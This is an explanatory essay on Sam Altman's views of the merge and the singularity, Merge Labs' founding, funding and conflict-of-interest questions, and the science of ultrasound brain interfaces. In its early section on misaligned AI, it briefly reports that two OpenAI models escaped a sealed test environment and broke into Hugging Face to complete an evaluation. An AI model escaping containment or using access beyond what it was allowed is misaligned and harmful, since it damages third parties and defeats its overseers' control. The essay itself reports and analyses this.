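Altman gave social media feeds as his one example of misaligned AI, in brackets in the first step of his plan. He wrote that their algorithms are "incredible at getting you to keep scrolling" and clearly understand people's short-term preferences, but do it by "exploiting something in your brain that overrides your long-term preference".

Suppose someone wants to be asleep by eleven. Her feed's algorithm predicts which post is most likely to keep her looking at the screen, shows it to her, and uses her reaction to improve the next prediction. Each time, she does want to see one more post. By half past midnight the algorithm has made hundreds of accurate predictions, and she has not done what she wanted with her evening. A more intelligent algorithm would only make this worse, because inaccurate predictions were not the cause.

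In 2017, Altman had cited the same feeds as evidence that the merge had begun. By his 2025 definition, one of the earliest forms of the merge was therefore misaligned. This is an awkward precedent for a device that connects directly to the brain, because the close connection between people and algorithms had made it easier for the algorithms to work against them.

The example started an argument among people who work on AI risk, part of which Mowshowitz reproduced. Eli Lifland, an AI forecaster, thought it gave the wrong impression by suggesting that the difficulty lies in choosing long-term goals over short-term ones. He was most worried that developers would be unable to align superintelligence with any goal at all. Jeffrey Ladish, an AI safety researcher, replied that Altman's target seemed right, because anyone who can align a system with a long-term goal has also solved the problem of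 aligning it with some goal, but he thought Altman was "wildly optimistic" about hitting it.

Mowshowitz liked the example as an illustration but pointed out that feeds are clearly aligned with the companies that run them, much as Altman had written in 2017. Mowshowitz argued that everyone knows how to build a feed that serves its users better and why companies don't. Even a feed that gave each user exactly what they wanted might be bad for society, for instance if it was so good that people stopped making new friends.

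So the example shows a conflict between a company's interests and its users' interests, not a company losing control of its own system. A better example of lost control came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), the models had targeted Hugging Face because it might have material that would help them complete the test. OpenAI had not asked for the attack and gained nothing from it. A company that wanted to fix its feeds could change what they optimise for, but OpenAI had already given these models a harmless goal, and they pursued it by breaking into another company.

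### "In the singularity"

Days after that disclosure, on the podcast Relentless, Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity". Marco Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in the Fortune article *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, contrasted this with Kurzweil's version, in which machine intelligence unmistakably overtakes humanity and progress becomes impossible to predict. Altman's singularity begins while people are still in control and daily life seems normal. But, as Quiroz-Gutierrez noted, people could then treat every new AI capability as another sign that it has arrived. A gradual singularity is reasonable to expect, but the idea is very hard to disprove.

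Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, judged Altman's claim by an older definition. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge described the singularity as the point at which machines exceed human intelligence and begin to improve themselves, so fast that people can no longer predict or control what happens. Riemer and Peter argue that current models don't meet this definition because their internal settings stay fixed after training. The models that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing it, and any improvement still requires people to start a new round of training or engineering. This is a good reason to doubt that Vinge's singularity has happened. It does not refute the loop Altman described in 2025, in which AI helps people build the next model, because that loop never required a model to rewrite itself while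 running.

By December 2026 Altman was placing the singularity slightly later. "We are on the eve of the singularity," he said on a podcast from the investment firm a16z, according to a Chinese translation of the interview, 凤凰网's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜，下一代AI将发明过去无法发明的东西* (2026). He also sounded much less sure that it would be gentle. He had ended his 2025 essay by hoping that humanity would scale "uneventfully through superintelligence", but now he said he did not have much confidence that people would be fine if companies started full recursive self-improvement. In a second translation, 凤凰网's *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (2026), he complains that machines develop on machine time while people still live on human time, which is close to the objection that even smooth progress can be too fast for people to keep up with.

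Altman's remedy was a shared limit on how much smarter than people AI systems may become. OpenAI had proposed defining it partly through perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions of the next piece of text are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so the limit would set a minimum perplexity. Altman wanted the limit because people find it harder to control what they cannot fully understand. He still wanted to keep power from concentrating in one company or person, as in the second step of his 2025 plan, but he now paired that goal with the principle that people must stay in charge of the future.

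BCIs came up here too, this time in connection with safety. Altman said the limit need not be permanent, because people may get smarter, either through better explanations from machines or through biological discoveries and brain interfaces. As people improved, AI could safely improve too. That would give BCIs a purpose they lacked in the 2025 essay, but only if they made people better at understanding AI, which no existing device does. It also makes the old question of who merges harder to avoid. If only some people get BCIs and the limit rises to match them, AI will move further beyond everyone else's understanding.

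## How Merge Labs was reported, founded and funded, August 2025 to January 2026

In mid-August 2025, two months after Altman published "The Gentle Singularity", the Financial Times reported that he was helping to start a BCI company called Merge Labs. *OpenAI, cofounder Sam Altman to take on Neuralink with new startup* (Levingston, Hammond and Fontanella-Khan, 2025) said the company wanted to raise $250 million at a valuation of $850 million, with much of the money probably coming from OpenAI's ventures team, citing three unnamed people with direct knowledge of the plans. Two of them said Altman had encouraged the investment and would launch the company with Alex Blania, who runs World. Altman would be a co-founder but would not have a day-to-day role or invest his own money. OpenAI declined to comment.

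A source familiar with the deal told TechCrunch that OpenAI had not yet committed to taking part and that the terms could change (Bort, 2025, *Sam Altman, OpenAI will reportedly back a startup that takes on Musk’s Neuralink*).

The Financial Times also overstated the link between the company and Altman's essays. Levingston and colleagues wrote that in 2017 he had speculated that the merge could come as soon as 2025, and that in 2025 he had suggested recent advances could soon produce high-bandwidth BCIs. But the 2017 essay gave 2025 as the earliest of other people's guesses, and the 2025 essay made good BCIs depend on a breakthrough that nobody had made yet. Altman was therefore helping to set up a company ahead of that breakthrough, rather than acting on a forecast whose date had arrived.

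At a dinner with reporters the same month, Altman said there was no deal yet, but that he wanted the read-only link to ChatGPT that eWeek reported, without having anything sewn to his brain. That is more modest than one possible form of merge in his 2017 essay, plugging electrodes into the brain. It is also narrower than what Merge Labs has since set out to build, which would influence brain activity as well as measure it.

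### Two groups of founders

Merge Labs brought together two groups that had separately been looking for a better BCI. Altman, Blania and Sandro Herbig made up the business side. They knew each other through Tools for Humanity, the company behind World, where Blania is chief executive and Herbig leads product and engineering. Blania told Core Memory that the three met "every kind of scientist you can imagine" and concluded that no existing approach would achieve what they wanted.

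Sumner Norman and Tyson Aflalo were meanwhile working on ultrasound BCIs at Forest Neurotech, a nonprofit research organisation in Los Angeles. The journalist Ashlee Vance put Altman in touch with Norman around September 2024, almost a year before the Financial Times report. Vance mentioned this in his launch story for Core Memory, which he based on a meeting with every founder except Altman. His story is the fullest account of how the company began, but he played a small part in those events. He was still frank about how early the work was.

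The third scientific founder, Mikhail Shapiro, is a professor at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). His involvement became public in October 2025, when The Verge reported that Altman had recruited him. *Altman’s rumored brain interface startup chases thought-to-ChatGPT dreams* (Buntz, 2025) repeated this in a research trade magazine on 28 October and still called the company "rumored". Shapiro was known for using ultrasound to study cells deep inside the body, which gave outsiders a strong clue about the company's plans. Much of Merge Labs' early technology came from his laboratory, according to Core Memory, and some of the people who developed it have joined the company.

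The link to Forest became public in December. A month later, WIRED's *OpenAI Invests in Sam Altman’s New Brain-Tech Startup Merge Labs* described Merge Labs as a spin-off from Forest and noted that WIRED had first reported the connection. That description is incomplete, since Altman, Blania and Herbig had no role in founding Forest and Shapiro brought technology from Caltech.

Forest was an unusual origin for a company whose investors will want a return, because it was a nonprofit. It was a "focused research organisation", a type of start-up that the charity Convergent Research pioneered to produce new scientific tools and data. In a 2024 Business Wire announcement, Forest named Norman, Aflalo and Will Biederman as its founders and promised to share its tools, research and discoveries with other scientists. Two of the three now sit on the board of Merge Labs.

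There is a good case for the move, because a small charity would struggle to pay for large clinical trials and a factory. Norman told Core Memory that as the work progressed, he began to think about a start-up that could take the technology further into the world. Merge Labs can use whatever Forest has published on the same terms as everyone else. But if Forest's best researchers make their next discovery at Merge Labs, the company can keep it private, and scientists who expected to share in it will lose out.

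Forest will continue as a nonprofit and collaborate with Merge Labs, according to a blog post by its parent organisation that WIRED cited. Researchers in the UK are testing Forest's miniature ultrasound device in an early safety trial. TechCrunch's *OpenAI invests in Sam Altman’s brain computer interface startup Merge Labs* quotes Merge Labs as expecting a "wonderful working relationship" with Forest, but the company would not confirm whether Norman and Aflalo would keep their positions at Forest. Neither WIRED nor TechCrunch reported what, if anything, Forest received in return for its help.

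### The launch

OpenAI announced its investment in Merge Labs on 15 January 2026, the same day the company launched publicly. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the six co-founders also make up the board. That gives Altman, one of the six, a formal say in how the company operates, even if he has no daily role.

It is less clear who runs the company from day to day. OpenAI did not name a chief executive in its announcement, and neither did Core Memory, TechCrunch or WIRED in their launch coverage. At least four of the six founders have other demanding jobs. Blania and Herbig said they would keep theirs at Tools for Humanity, Shapiro intends to keep teaching at Caltech, and Altman runs OpenAI. Merge Labs says on its hiring page that every employee has the title "Member of Staff", with their speciality inserted before "Staff", and that candidates meet the founders before they get an offer.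 This suggests that the founders share the management, though the company has not explained how.

The round raised $252 million, according to Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026). TechCrunch's source put it at $250 million, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) gives both figures. Either is far more than the few million dollars usually raised in a seed round, a start-up's first major fundraising. The other investors included Bain Capital and Gabe Newell, co-founder of the video-game company Valve.

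The launch settled some of what unnamed people had told reporters in August, but not all of it:

| Reported in August 2025 | Position after the launch |
|---|---|
| Altman and Blania will co-found the company | OpenAI confirmed this and named four more founders |
| OpenAI may invest | OpenAI confirmed that it had invested, but gave no sum |
| Much of the money will come from OpenAI | An unnamed source told TechCrunch that OpenAI wrote the largest cheque |
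| The company wants $250 million | Bloomberg and Core Memory reported $252 million |
| The valuation is $850 million | This still rests on unnamed sources |
| Altman will have no day-to-day role | OpenAI calls him a co-founder "in a personal capacity", and he sits on the board |
| Altman will not invest his own money | Neither OpenAI's statement nor the launch coverage addresses this |

The missing details are mostly financial, and they are the ones that matter most for judging whether OpenAI got a fair deal.

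### OpenAI's reasons for investing

OpenAI justified the investment by arguing that technology becomes more powerful and useful each time people gain a more direct way to express what they want. The mouse and the touchscreen are good examples, because both made computers usable for people who would never have learned to type commands.

Today's BCIs are harder to fit into that history. Most people can already talk to ChatGPT, and much faster than T15 could communicate through his implant. A BCI would be an improvement for them only if it carried much more information than speech, or something that people find hard to put into words. OpenAI wrote that Merge Labs was developing interfaces with "much higher bandwidth", which describes the goal.

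OpenAI also promised to work with the company on "scientific foundation models and other frontier tools". A foundation model is a large AI model that developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks. OpenAI did not say what these models would do. They might help design the biological parts of the system, since OpenAI expects AI to speed up bioengineering, neuroscience and device engineering, or they might learn to interpret brain activity. WIRED reported that Synchron, the stent company, is working with the chipmaker Nvidia to build models that interpret brain activity, using large amounts of brain data.

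Researchers had to fit T15's decoder to his own brain signals. A model trained on brain recordings from many people might need only small corrections for each new user, which could save them a lot of training. Building such a model requires a great many recordings, and OpenAI did not say who would collect them, whether it would have access to them, or whether Merge Labs would be free to use AI from OpenAI's competitors.

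Those terms would show how closely the two businesses are meant to work together. TechCrunch suggested that Merge Labs could become a remote control for OpenAI's software, bringing OpenAI more users if the device succeeds. OpenAI was already developing a screenless device with the former Apple designer Jony Ive, whose start-up io it had bought in 2025. A BCI would go further by removing the need to speak or move.

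### A rival to Neuralink?

Most of the press presented Merge Labs as the latest round in the feud between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Preston, in *Sam Altman’s new startup wants to merge machines and humans*, told readers of The Verge who had enjoyed the quarrel to get ready for "a whole new chapter". Bowden (2026), in *Sam Altman’s Merge Labs Receives Backing From OpenAI*, wrote that OpenAI's investment would further the competition between the two men. Musk had helped found OpenAI, left its board in 2018 after clashing with Altman, started the rival xAI in 2023 and gone to court to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company.

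OpenAI's announcement mentioned neither Musk nor Neuralink, and Merge Labs described a purpose much broader than competition. It wrote that an interface with neurons at scale could restore lost abilities, support healthier brain states, bring people closer to one another and expand what they can create "alongside advanced AI". Bloomberg reported that entrepreneurs and investors in Silicon Valley expect AI to become so advanced that people will be willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains. Such compulsion would seem to conflict with Merge Labs' stated aim of maximising human agency.

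Merge Labs and Neuralink will probably compete for researchers, investors and eventually customers. In January 2026, though, at least 12 people had a Neuralink implant, while Merge Labs was a new laboratory with a couple of dozen employees. Core Memory reported that Merge Labs would start with medical trials, as its rivals had. TechCrunch described the company as more interested in a Silicon Valley fantasy of superhuman abilities than in medicine. Both descriptions can be true, since the founders see patients as the first users of something they hope to offer to everyone.

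TechCrunch also wrote that Merge Labs intended to work "noninvasively", but the company promised only to avoid implants "into brain tissue". According to Core Memory, the company's first device might sit on the dura, the membrane that surrounds the brain. That would keep it out of brain tissue, but a surgeon would have to open the skull to put it there.

OpenAI had invested in a company that its own chief executive had co-founded. The feud made a good story, but it drew attention away from this more unusual part of the deal.

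### The conflict of interest

Altman was on both sides of OpenAI's investment in Merge Labs, because he runs OpenAI and is a founder and director of Merge Labs. A low valuation favored OpenAI as an investor, while a high one favored the founders. If the reported $850 million valuation includes the new money, the investors' $252 million bought them about 30% of the company. At half that valuation, it would have bought them about 59%.

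Altman's potential gain depends on the size of his stake, which is not public. He reportedly would not invest his own money, but he could still have a stake, because founders normally receive shares for starting a company without paying much for them. TechCrunch refers to Merge Labs as a start-up that Altman owns. At an $850 million valuation, every 1% of the company is worth $8.5 million on paper.

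Altman's conflict of interest is sharper because he has little direct financial stake in OpenAI. Jin and Clark (2026) reported in *Sam Altman's Side Hustles Blur the Line*, published in The Wall Street Journal, that he has no direct equity in the company and that it paid him $66,000 in 2024. If OpenAI paid too much for its share of Merge Labs, he would lose almost nothing directly, while any shares he held in Merge Labs would be worth more. Public company boards try to prevent this by paying executives largely in shares and limiting what they can own elsewhere.

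TechCrunch and Bowden both called the investment circular. The word usually describes deals where a company invests in a customer and gets the money back as sales, which makes demand for its products look stronger than it is. Neither reported that Merge Labs had agreed to buy anything from OpenAI. TechCrunch's more serious complaint was that Altman was using the resources of a company he runs to increase the value of a company he owns.

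OpenAI justified the deal by arguing that BCIs are an important new frontier for anyone who wants to use AI. That also raises the question of why its chief executive pursued them in a personal capacity. If OpenAI had started the project, it would have owned all of it. A separate company can offer scientists a large share of the rewards and raise money from outsiders, who then carry part of the risk if the science fails. By April 2026 OpenAI was also telling its employees that it had too many side projects, according to Jin and Clark. These are reasonable grounds for a separate company, but they would have applied equally to one in which Altman had no stake.

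The rest of the defence is fairly strong. OpenAI disclosed the connection when it announced the investment and named Altman as a co-founder of Merge Labs. The sum was also small for OpenAI. Even if it had provided the entire $252 million, that would be about 0.03% of the $852 billion at which investors valued OpenAI in spring 2026. Bain Capital and Newell invested in the same round, and they had no obvious reason to overpay for Altman's benefit. Their participation is only a partial check on the price, because OpenAI's money and promise of technical help made Merge Labs more attractive to the other investors.

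Company law generally permits deals like this one. The usual safeguard is for the executive to disclose his interest and withdraw from the decision, and for directors who have nothing to gain to approve the terms. OpenAI's audit committee could have done this. A new board set up the committee after OpenAI fired and reinstated Altman in November 2023, and gave it the job of reviewing potential conflicts involving directors and officers. The board also adopted a stricter conflict-of-interest policy, which it never published. Some of the directors who had fired Altman felt they knew too little about his investments to tell how he might benefit from OpenAI's deals.

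OpenAI did not say in its January statement whether the audit committee had reviewed the Merge Labs investment, whether Altman had withdrawn from the decision, or who had negotiated the price. The review may well have been thorough, but outsiders cannot verify that without those details.

### Congress, the states and the courts

The best evidence of how OpenAI handles Altman's conflicts of interest comes from Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which he is one of the largest investors. He proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion at a valuation of roughly $35 billion, up from $5.4 billion in January 2025. Some OpenAI employees were unnerved by the proposal and avoided a chat channel about it because they worried their comments might end up in court.

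OpenAI turned the investment down, according to *A WSJ report finds Sam Altman sought OpenAI investment in companies* (2026), a summary of the Journal's reporting in the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks. This counts in OpenAI's favour because it shows the company can refuse its chief executive. However, OpenAI also secured the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's electricity by 2035, and Helion used that agreement to attract other investors.

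Altman later testified that he had suggested Helion to OpenAI's board but recused himself from the key negotiations, according to Oninvest's *Secret billionaires, Altman's portfolio and Mars*. Recusal keeps an executive out of the final decision, but employees still know what he wants. If the Financial Times' sources were right that he encouraged the Merge Labs investment, the same problem could have arisen there, even with a careful board.

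The Journal's article prompted an investigation by the House Oversight Committee. On 8 May 2026 its Republican chairman, James Comer, wrote to Altman that the committee was investigating whether money from nonprofits was artificially inflating the value of start-ups in which executives had an interest (House Oversight Committee, 2026). He requested, by 22 May, a briefing on the audit committee's work and all of OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies since 2015. Comer discussed Helion at length but did not name Merge Labs.

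Its theory fits Merge Labs only loosely. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, but SiliconANGLE identifies the investor as OpenAI Group PBC, the for-profit business. The charge of inflating a valuation would also be hard to test. Helion already had a valuation, which Altman's proposal would have multiplied more than sixfold. Merge Labs was raising money for the first time, so it had no earlier valuation for comparison, and its largest investor helped to set the price.

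The committee also noted that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, has stakes in two start-ups that Altman backed and in Altman's family fund. An executive with those ties may find it harder to object when Altman brings OpenAI a deal, although nothing in the letter suggests that Brockman acted improperly.

Six Republican state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, to investigate claims that Altman had pressed OpenAI to invest in companies he partly owned. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO* explains that state officials took an interest because pension funds and small investors would bear part of the cost of any self-dealing. Once OpenAI sells shares to the public, these investors will own some automatically through index funds.

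Musk's lawyers also raised the subject during the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI in Oakland. They questioned Altman about OpenAI's dealings with Helion, the payments company Stripe and the chip company Cerebras, all companies in which Altman has a financial stake, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Altman told the court that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". The advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. The case was about whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed OpenAI's original mission as a nonprofit, so the jury did not have to decide whether OpenAI should have invested in Merge Labs.

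A stock-market listing would probably reveal more than any of these inquiries. US securities rules require a company going public to describe recent transactions above $120,000 in which an executive has a material interest. OpenAI's investment in Merge Labs was almost certainly far larger, so a filing would have to explain Altman's interest in it unless his stake turned out to be trivial.

### Since the launch

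Merge Labs has announced little since January 2026, and much of what it has published is for job applicants. By June its hiring page described a process of about four weeks, in which some candidates give a short seminar on their research instead of a take-home assignment. The page listed separate career ladders for science, machine learning, software and hardware. The mission was the same as at launch, including the plan to connect with neurons through molecules rather than electrodes.

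The company seems to have grown slightly. Vance reported a couple of dozen employees in January, and *Merge Labs*, an entry in Built In Boston's directory of technology employers, listed 32 in May. The directory may not be very reliable, because it also lists the staff as working remotely, while Vance visited a Bay Area headquarters with large laboratories.

A long silence is normal for a research company at this stage, but it means the best evidence about whether the technology could work is still the research its founders published before starting the company.

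## How Merge Labs plans to read the brain with ultrasound

Merge Labs wants to combine functional ultrasound and molecular reporters, two techniques its scientific founders worked on before starting the company. Functional ultrasound uses sound waves to detect the changes in blood flow that follow brain activity. Molecular reporters are engineered proteins that make a cell's activity visible to an outside instrument, in this case an ultrasound scanner. Functional ultrasound already works in people who have a gap or a special window in their skull, but the reporters have worked only in cells and mice.

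### From a pulse of sound to a map of activity

An ultrasound probe contains a row of small elements that turn electricity into vibrations and vibrations back into electricity. The probe sends a pulse into the tissue and picks up the echoes, which come from wherever the sound meets something different from its surroundings, such as a red blood cell. Echoes from deeper in the tissue take longer to return, so the delay shows how deep the source is. Sound travels through the brain at about 1,500 metres a second, so an echo from 5 centimetres down returns after about 67 millionths of a second.

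A conventional ultrasound scanner sweeps a narrow beam across the tissue and builds its picture line by line. Functional ultrasound has to be faster, so it sends out a flat wave that covers the whole field and gets a complete image from a single pulse. Mineault (2026), in *Functional ultrasound imaging from scratch*, calculates that a scanner looking 5 centimetres deep could take about 15,000 such images a second. In practice, the scanner combines pulses sent at several angles into each image, which gives fewer but better images.

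Speed matters because it lets software separate blood from everything else. Brain tissue shifts slightly with each breath and heartbeat, but neighbouring parts of it move together. Blood cells tumble past one another, so their echoes flicker. The software filters out the shared movement and measures the flicker at each point. A stronger flicker means more blood is moving there.

When neurons fire they use energy, and nearby vessels widen to bring more blood. Functional ultrasound detects this change in blood supply, not the firing itself, and researchers infer from it that nearby neurons have been active. Mineault writes that the ultrasound signal can rise by up to 20%, compared with a few per cent in functional MRI, which relies on the same response.

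This makes it slow. A system can produce a new image every 200 to 500 milliseconds, but the blood response limits its effective time resolution to one or two seconds, according to *Applications of functional ultrasound brain-computer interfaces in neurological diseases* (Zhang, 2026). People say between two and five words in that time. A fixed delay would be annoying but tolerable. The larger problem is that the blood response blends together everything the neurons did during those seconds. T15's electrodes, by contrast, gave his decoder new measurements every ten milliseconds.

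### Why detail costs depth

An ultrasound image can normally show nothing much smaller than the wavelength of the sound, which is easy to work out:

wavelength = speed of sound ÷ frequency

- At 15 MHz (15 million vibrations a second): 1,500 ÷ 15,000,000 = 0.0001 metres, or 0.1 millimetres
- At 1 MHz: 1,500 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.0015 metres, or 1.5 millimetres

The human brain averages about 70,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, so a cube 0.1 millimetres across contains about 70 neurons and one 1.5 millimetres across contains more than 200,000. Neither resolution is close to a single neuron, but the finer one, at 15 MHz, is clearly better for decoding what a person intends.

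Tissue absorbs high frequencies much more strongly than low ones. As a rule of thumb, soft tissue weakens ultrasound by about half a decibel per centimetre for every megahertz. A pulse that echoes from 5 centimetres deep travels 10 centimetres in total. At 1 MHz it loses 5 decibels and returns with about a third of its power, while at 15 MHz it loses 75 decibels and returns with about one thirty-millionth.

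Norman told Core Memory that ultrasound can reach large parts of the brain, if not all of it, at a resolution of 100 microns (0.1 millimetres). That reach and that resolution are each reasonable, but the wavelength formula and the rule of thumb suggest that achieving both at once is very hard. In his own monkey experiments, the 0.1-millimetre images reached 16 millimetres deep. That is much deeper than most electrodes can record, but the middle of a human brain is several centimetres down.

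Bone absorbs more sound than soft tissue does. It also distorts the wave, because sound travels much faster in bone and the skull varies in thickness, so different parts of the wave come out the other side at different times. *Microscale acoustic metamaterials as conformal sonotransparent skull prostheses*, a paper on materials for replacing bone, puts the usual range for functional ultrasound at 5 to 15 MHz, where the skull weakens and distorts the signal. Ultrasound treatments that pass through the skull use 0.2 to 1 MHz, but those frequencies are too low for detailed imaging, so most experiments so far have involved animals or people with part of the skull missing.

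### Decoding planned movements in monkeys

*Single-trial decoding of movement intentions using functional ultrasound neuroimaging* (Norman, Maresca and colleagues, 2021) tested whether blood flow could reveal what an animal was about to do. Shapiro was one of the two senior researchers. A monkey looked at the centre of a screen while a target flashed on the left or right. It had to remember the side for about four seconds, then move its eyes there. In another version, it kept its eyes still and moved a joystick.

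The team had opened the skulls of two monkeys above the posterior parietal cortex, an area that helps plan movements. They rested the probe on the dura without piercing it. Once a second, the probe imaged a slice 12.8 millimetres wide and 0.4 millimetres thick. A decoder then tried to predict which way the monkey was going to move from the images taken during the wait.

Over 2,441 eye-movement trials and 1,480 joystick trials, the decoder predicted the direction of eye movements with 78.6% average accuracy and hand movements with 88.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions became better than chance about two seconds after the target flashed, roughly two seconds before the monkey moved. This was good evidence that blood flow carries information about intentions, but the researchers decoded the recordings afterwards, so the monkeys did not control anything.

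They did in the next experiment. Griggs, Norman and colleagues (2023), in *Decoding motor plans using a closed-loop ultrasonic brain–machine interface*, fed two images a second into a decoder while two monkeys did the task. After 100 ordinary trials to train the decoder, each monkey kept its eyes on the centre of the screen and the computer moved a cursor to wherever the decoder predicted. The monkey got a drink if the prediction was right. These are the average results when the decoder also had data from an earlier day:

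| Task | Monkey P | Monkey L | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two eye-movement directions, share correct | 80% | 67% | 50% |
| Eight eye-movement directions, average error | 38° | 71° | 90° |
| Two hand-movement directions, share correct | 65% | No results | 50% |

The difference between the monkeys is large. Monkey L's results were better than chance but would make for a very frustrating cursor.

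In one of monkey P's best sessions, the decoder picked the right direction out of eight 45% of the time, where guessing would give 12.5%, and most of its mistakes landed next to the right answer. The scoring formula used for T15's cursor subtracts wrong selections from correct ones, so it would give this session a score below zero. A more forgiving formula counts the information in an unreliable choice:

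bits per choice = log₂N + P·log₂P + (1 − P)·log₂[(1 − P) ÷ (N − 1)]

With N = 8 directions and P = 0.45, each prediction carried about 0.46 bits. The true figure is somewhat higher, because the formula assumes that mistakes are spread evenly. Trials came roughly 20 seconds apart, so the rate was less than a hundredth of T15's 2.90 bits per second. That comparison is unfair to ultrasound, because the researchers built a long wait into every trial. The decoder used the last three images before each prediction, which cover about 1.5 seconds. If a monkey could have made a new choice that often, the rate would still have been only about a tenth of T15's.

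Griggs and colleagues acknowledge that their ultrasound results were comparable to those of scalp caps, which can typically distinguish movements along two dimensions with 70–90% accuracy. Because a cap needs no surgery, these results alone would give little reason to open anyone's skull for ultrasound.

The case for ultrasound rests on its potential. The most useful signals came from 5 to 9 millimetres below the surface, too deep for surface electrodes. The decoder was also unusually stable. Decoders for penetrating electrodes usually need daily retraining because it is hard to find the same neurons again. An ultrasound image shows the blood vessels, so software can align a new image with an old one in under a minute. The 45% session started with data from 42 days earlier, and the decoder beat chance after 13 trials. In earlier work, imaging through a monkey's dura lost little sensitivity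 over two and a half years.

The method also has plenty of room to improve, since the probe imaged a single thin slice, most of which contributed nothing to the predictions, and the decoder was a simple linear one. Griggs and colleagues expect three-dimensional imaging and neural networks to help. According to Zhang, later offline work has raised accuracy for eight directions above 70% and distinguished between intentions to bend different fingers. Zhang adds that all the evidence on decoding movements comes from animals. The group's newest monkey paper, *Functional ultrasound neuroimaging reveals mesoscopic organization of saccades* (Griggs, Norman and colleagues, 2025), describes how one of these brain areas is organised for eye movements, which should help researchers decide where to aim a probe.

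### Imaging people through a gap in the skull

Surgeons have used functional ultrasound on people since at least 2017. *Intraoperative Functional Ultrasound Imaging of Human Brain Activity* (Imbault, Chauvet et al., 2017) describes placing a probe on exposed brains during operations and mapping the regions that responded to a task, in awake and anaesthetised patients. The images showed detail down to a quarter of a millimetre. Such maps could help a surgeon avoid important areas while removing a tumour, but the method worked only in an operating theatre.

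The founders' best-known human experiment got round that problem with an acoustic window, a skull implant that ultrasound can pass through. Claire Rabut, Norman, Shapiro and colleagues described it in *Science Translational Medicine* in 2024, and Shapiro Lab's *Acoustic window to the human brain* announced the result. HospiMedica's *Functional Ultrasound Imaging Records Brain Activity through Transparent Skull Implant* explains that the team first tried several implant materials in rats and got the clearest images through a thin sheet of PMMA, a plastic similar to plexiglass. They then had a custom PMMA implant made for a man who needed part of his skull rebuilt after a head injury.

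The man played a video game and a guitar while the researchers used a probe outside his head to image areas involved in coordinating movement, according to ITC.ua. They could map the activity for each task and tell from the images whether he was playing the game or resting. This is decoding in a person, but a very basic kind that falls well short of identifying a direction or a word. The study also had only one patient. The researchers said they needed more participants to establish how the images relate to particular brain functions, Medical Xpress (2024) reported.

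*Functional Ultrasound Imaging of Auditory Responses in Comatose Patients* (2025), from another group, reports responses to sound in three people in deep comas, each missing part of the skull after surgery. The 7.8 MHz probe showed detail down to 0.3 millimetres, coarser than in the monkeys, as the wavelength formula predicts. A delay of a second or two hardly matters to a doctor trying to find out whether a patient can hear, so functional ultrasound suits medical uses like this one much better than it suits controlling a computer.

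Forest's UK safety trial also avoids imaging through bone. It recruits patients who are missing part of the skull after surgery and places the nonprofit's miniature device over the gap, outside the scalp. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a UK government body, is funding the trial. Merge Labs needs to know whether a small device is safe and gives usable images in a hospital, and the trial can establish both, but not whether the device would work through a healthy person's skull.

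### Aleph's image through an intact skull

In June 2026 a start-up called Aleph came closer to that goal. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) presents a three-dimensional image of the blood vessels in a living person's brain, taken through the intact skull. Aleph says that, to its knowledge, this is the most detailed image of its kind, and that its resolution is 100 times finer by volume than that of a comparable CT scan, or between four and five times finer in each direction. The image shows arterioles, the small branches that lead from arteries towards the capillaries.

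Aleph got past the wavelength limit with microbubbles, tiny pockets of gas in fatty shells. The team infused the bubbles, which US regulators have approved for medical imaging, into the bloodstream for four minutes. Each bubble appears as a blob about one wavelength wide, but if the bubbles are far enough apart, software can locate the centre of each blob to within much less than a wavelength. As the bubbles drift along, millions of these centres trace out the blood vessels.

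The result is impressive, and it suggests that the human skull is less of a barrier than it once seemed. But the image shows blood vessels, which stay in the same places whatever a person is thinking. To decode thoughts, a scanner has to measure small changes in blood flow from one second to the next, and Aleph needed four minutes to build a single image.

The method also depends on the bubbles. Nobody would want an infusion each time they used a computer, so Aleph aims to image blood flow without them. This is harder because red blood cells return much weaker echoes, and Aleph acknowledges that its technique for getting past the wavelength limit works only with bubbles. It hopes that machine learning will recover the missing detail. Aleph says standard software keeps just 0.1% of the data an ultrasound probe collects, which leaves a lot to search, though much of it may be noise.

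Aleph has a good argument for using blood flow. Researchers have used functional MRI scans to reconstruct recognisable versions of the pictures people were looking at, such as a double-decker bus. Functional MRI measures the same slow blood response, so a slow signal can still contain a lot of information if it comes from enough places at once. But it probably can't keep up with someone's speech.

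Functional imaging through an intact skull already works in mice, whose skulls are very thin. Columbia University's *New Publication in Nature Scientific Reports by Jonas Bendig* (2026) describes an experiment that used it to follow changes in blood flow after pulses of focused ultrasound. Will Biederman, the Forest co-founder who led the work on its miniature device, now runs Bridge Neurotech, which wants to read human brain activity through the skull with a wearable device. In October, Constantin (2026) reported in *The pieces are finally in place* that Bridge was enrolling healthy adults and people with certain plastic skull implants for its first human study. Comparing the two groups would show directly how much signal is lost in bone.

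### Proteins that report a neuron's activity

Merge Labs hopes that molecular reporters will let ultrasound detect the activity of neurons themselves, which better imaging of blood flow would not do.

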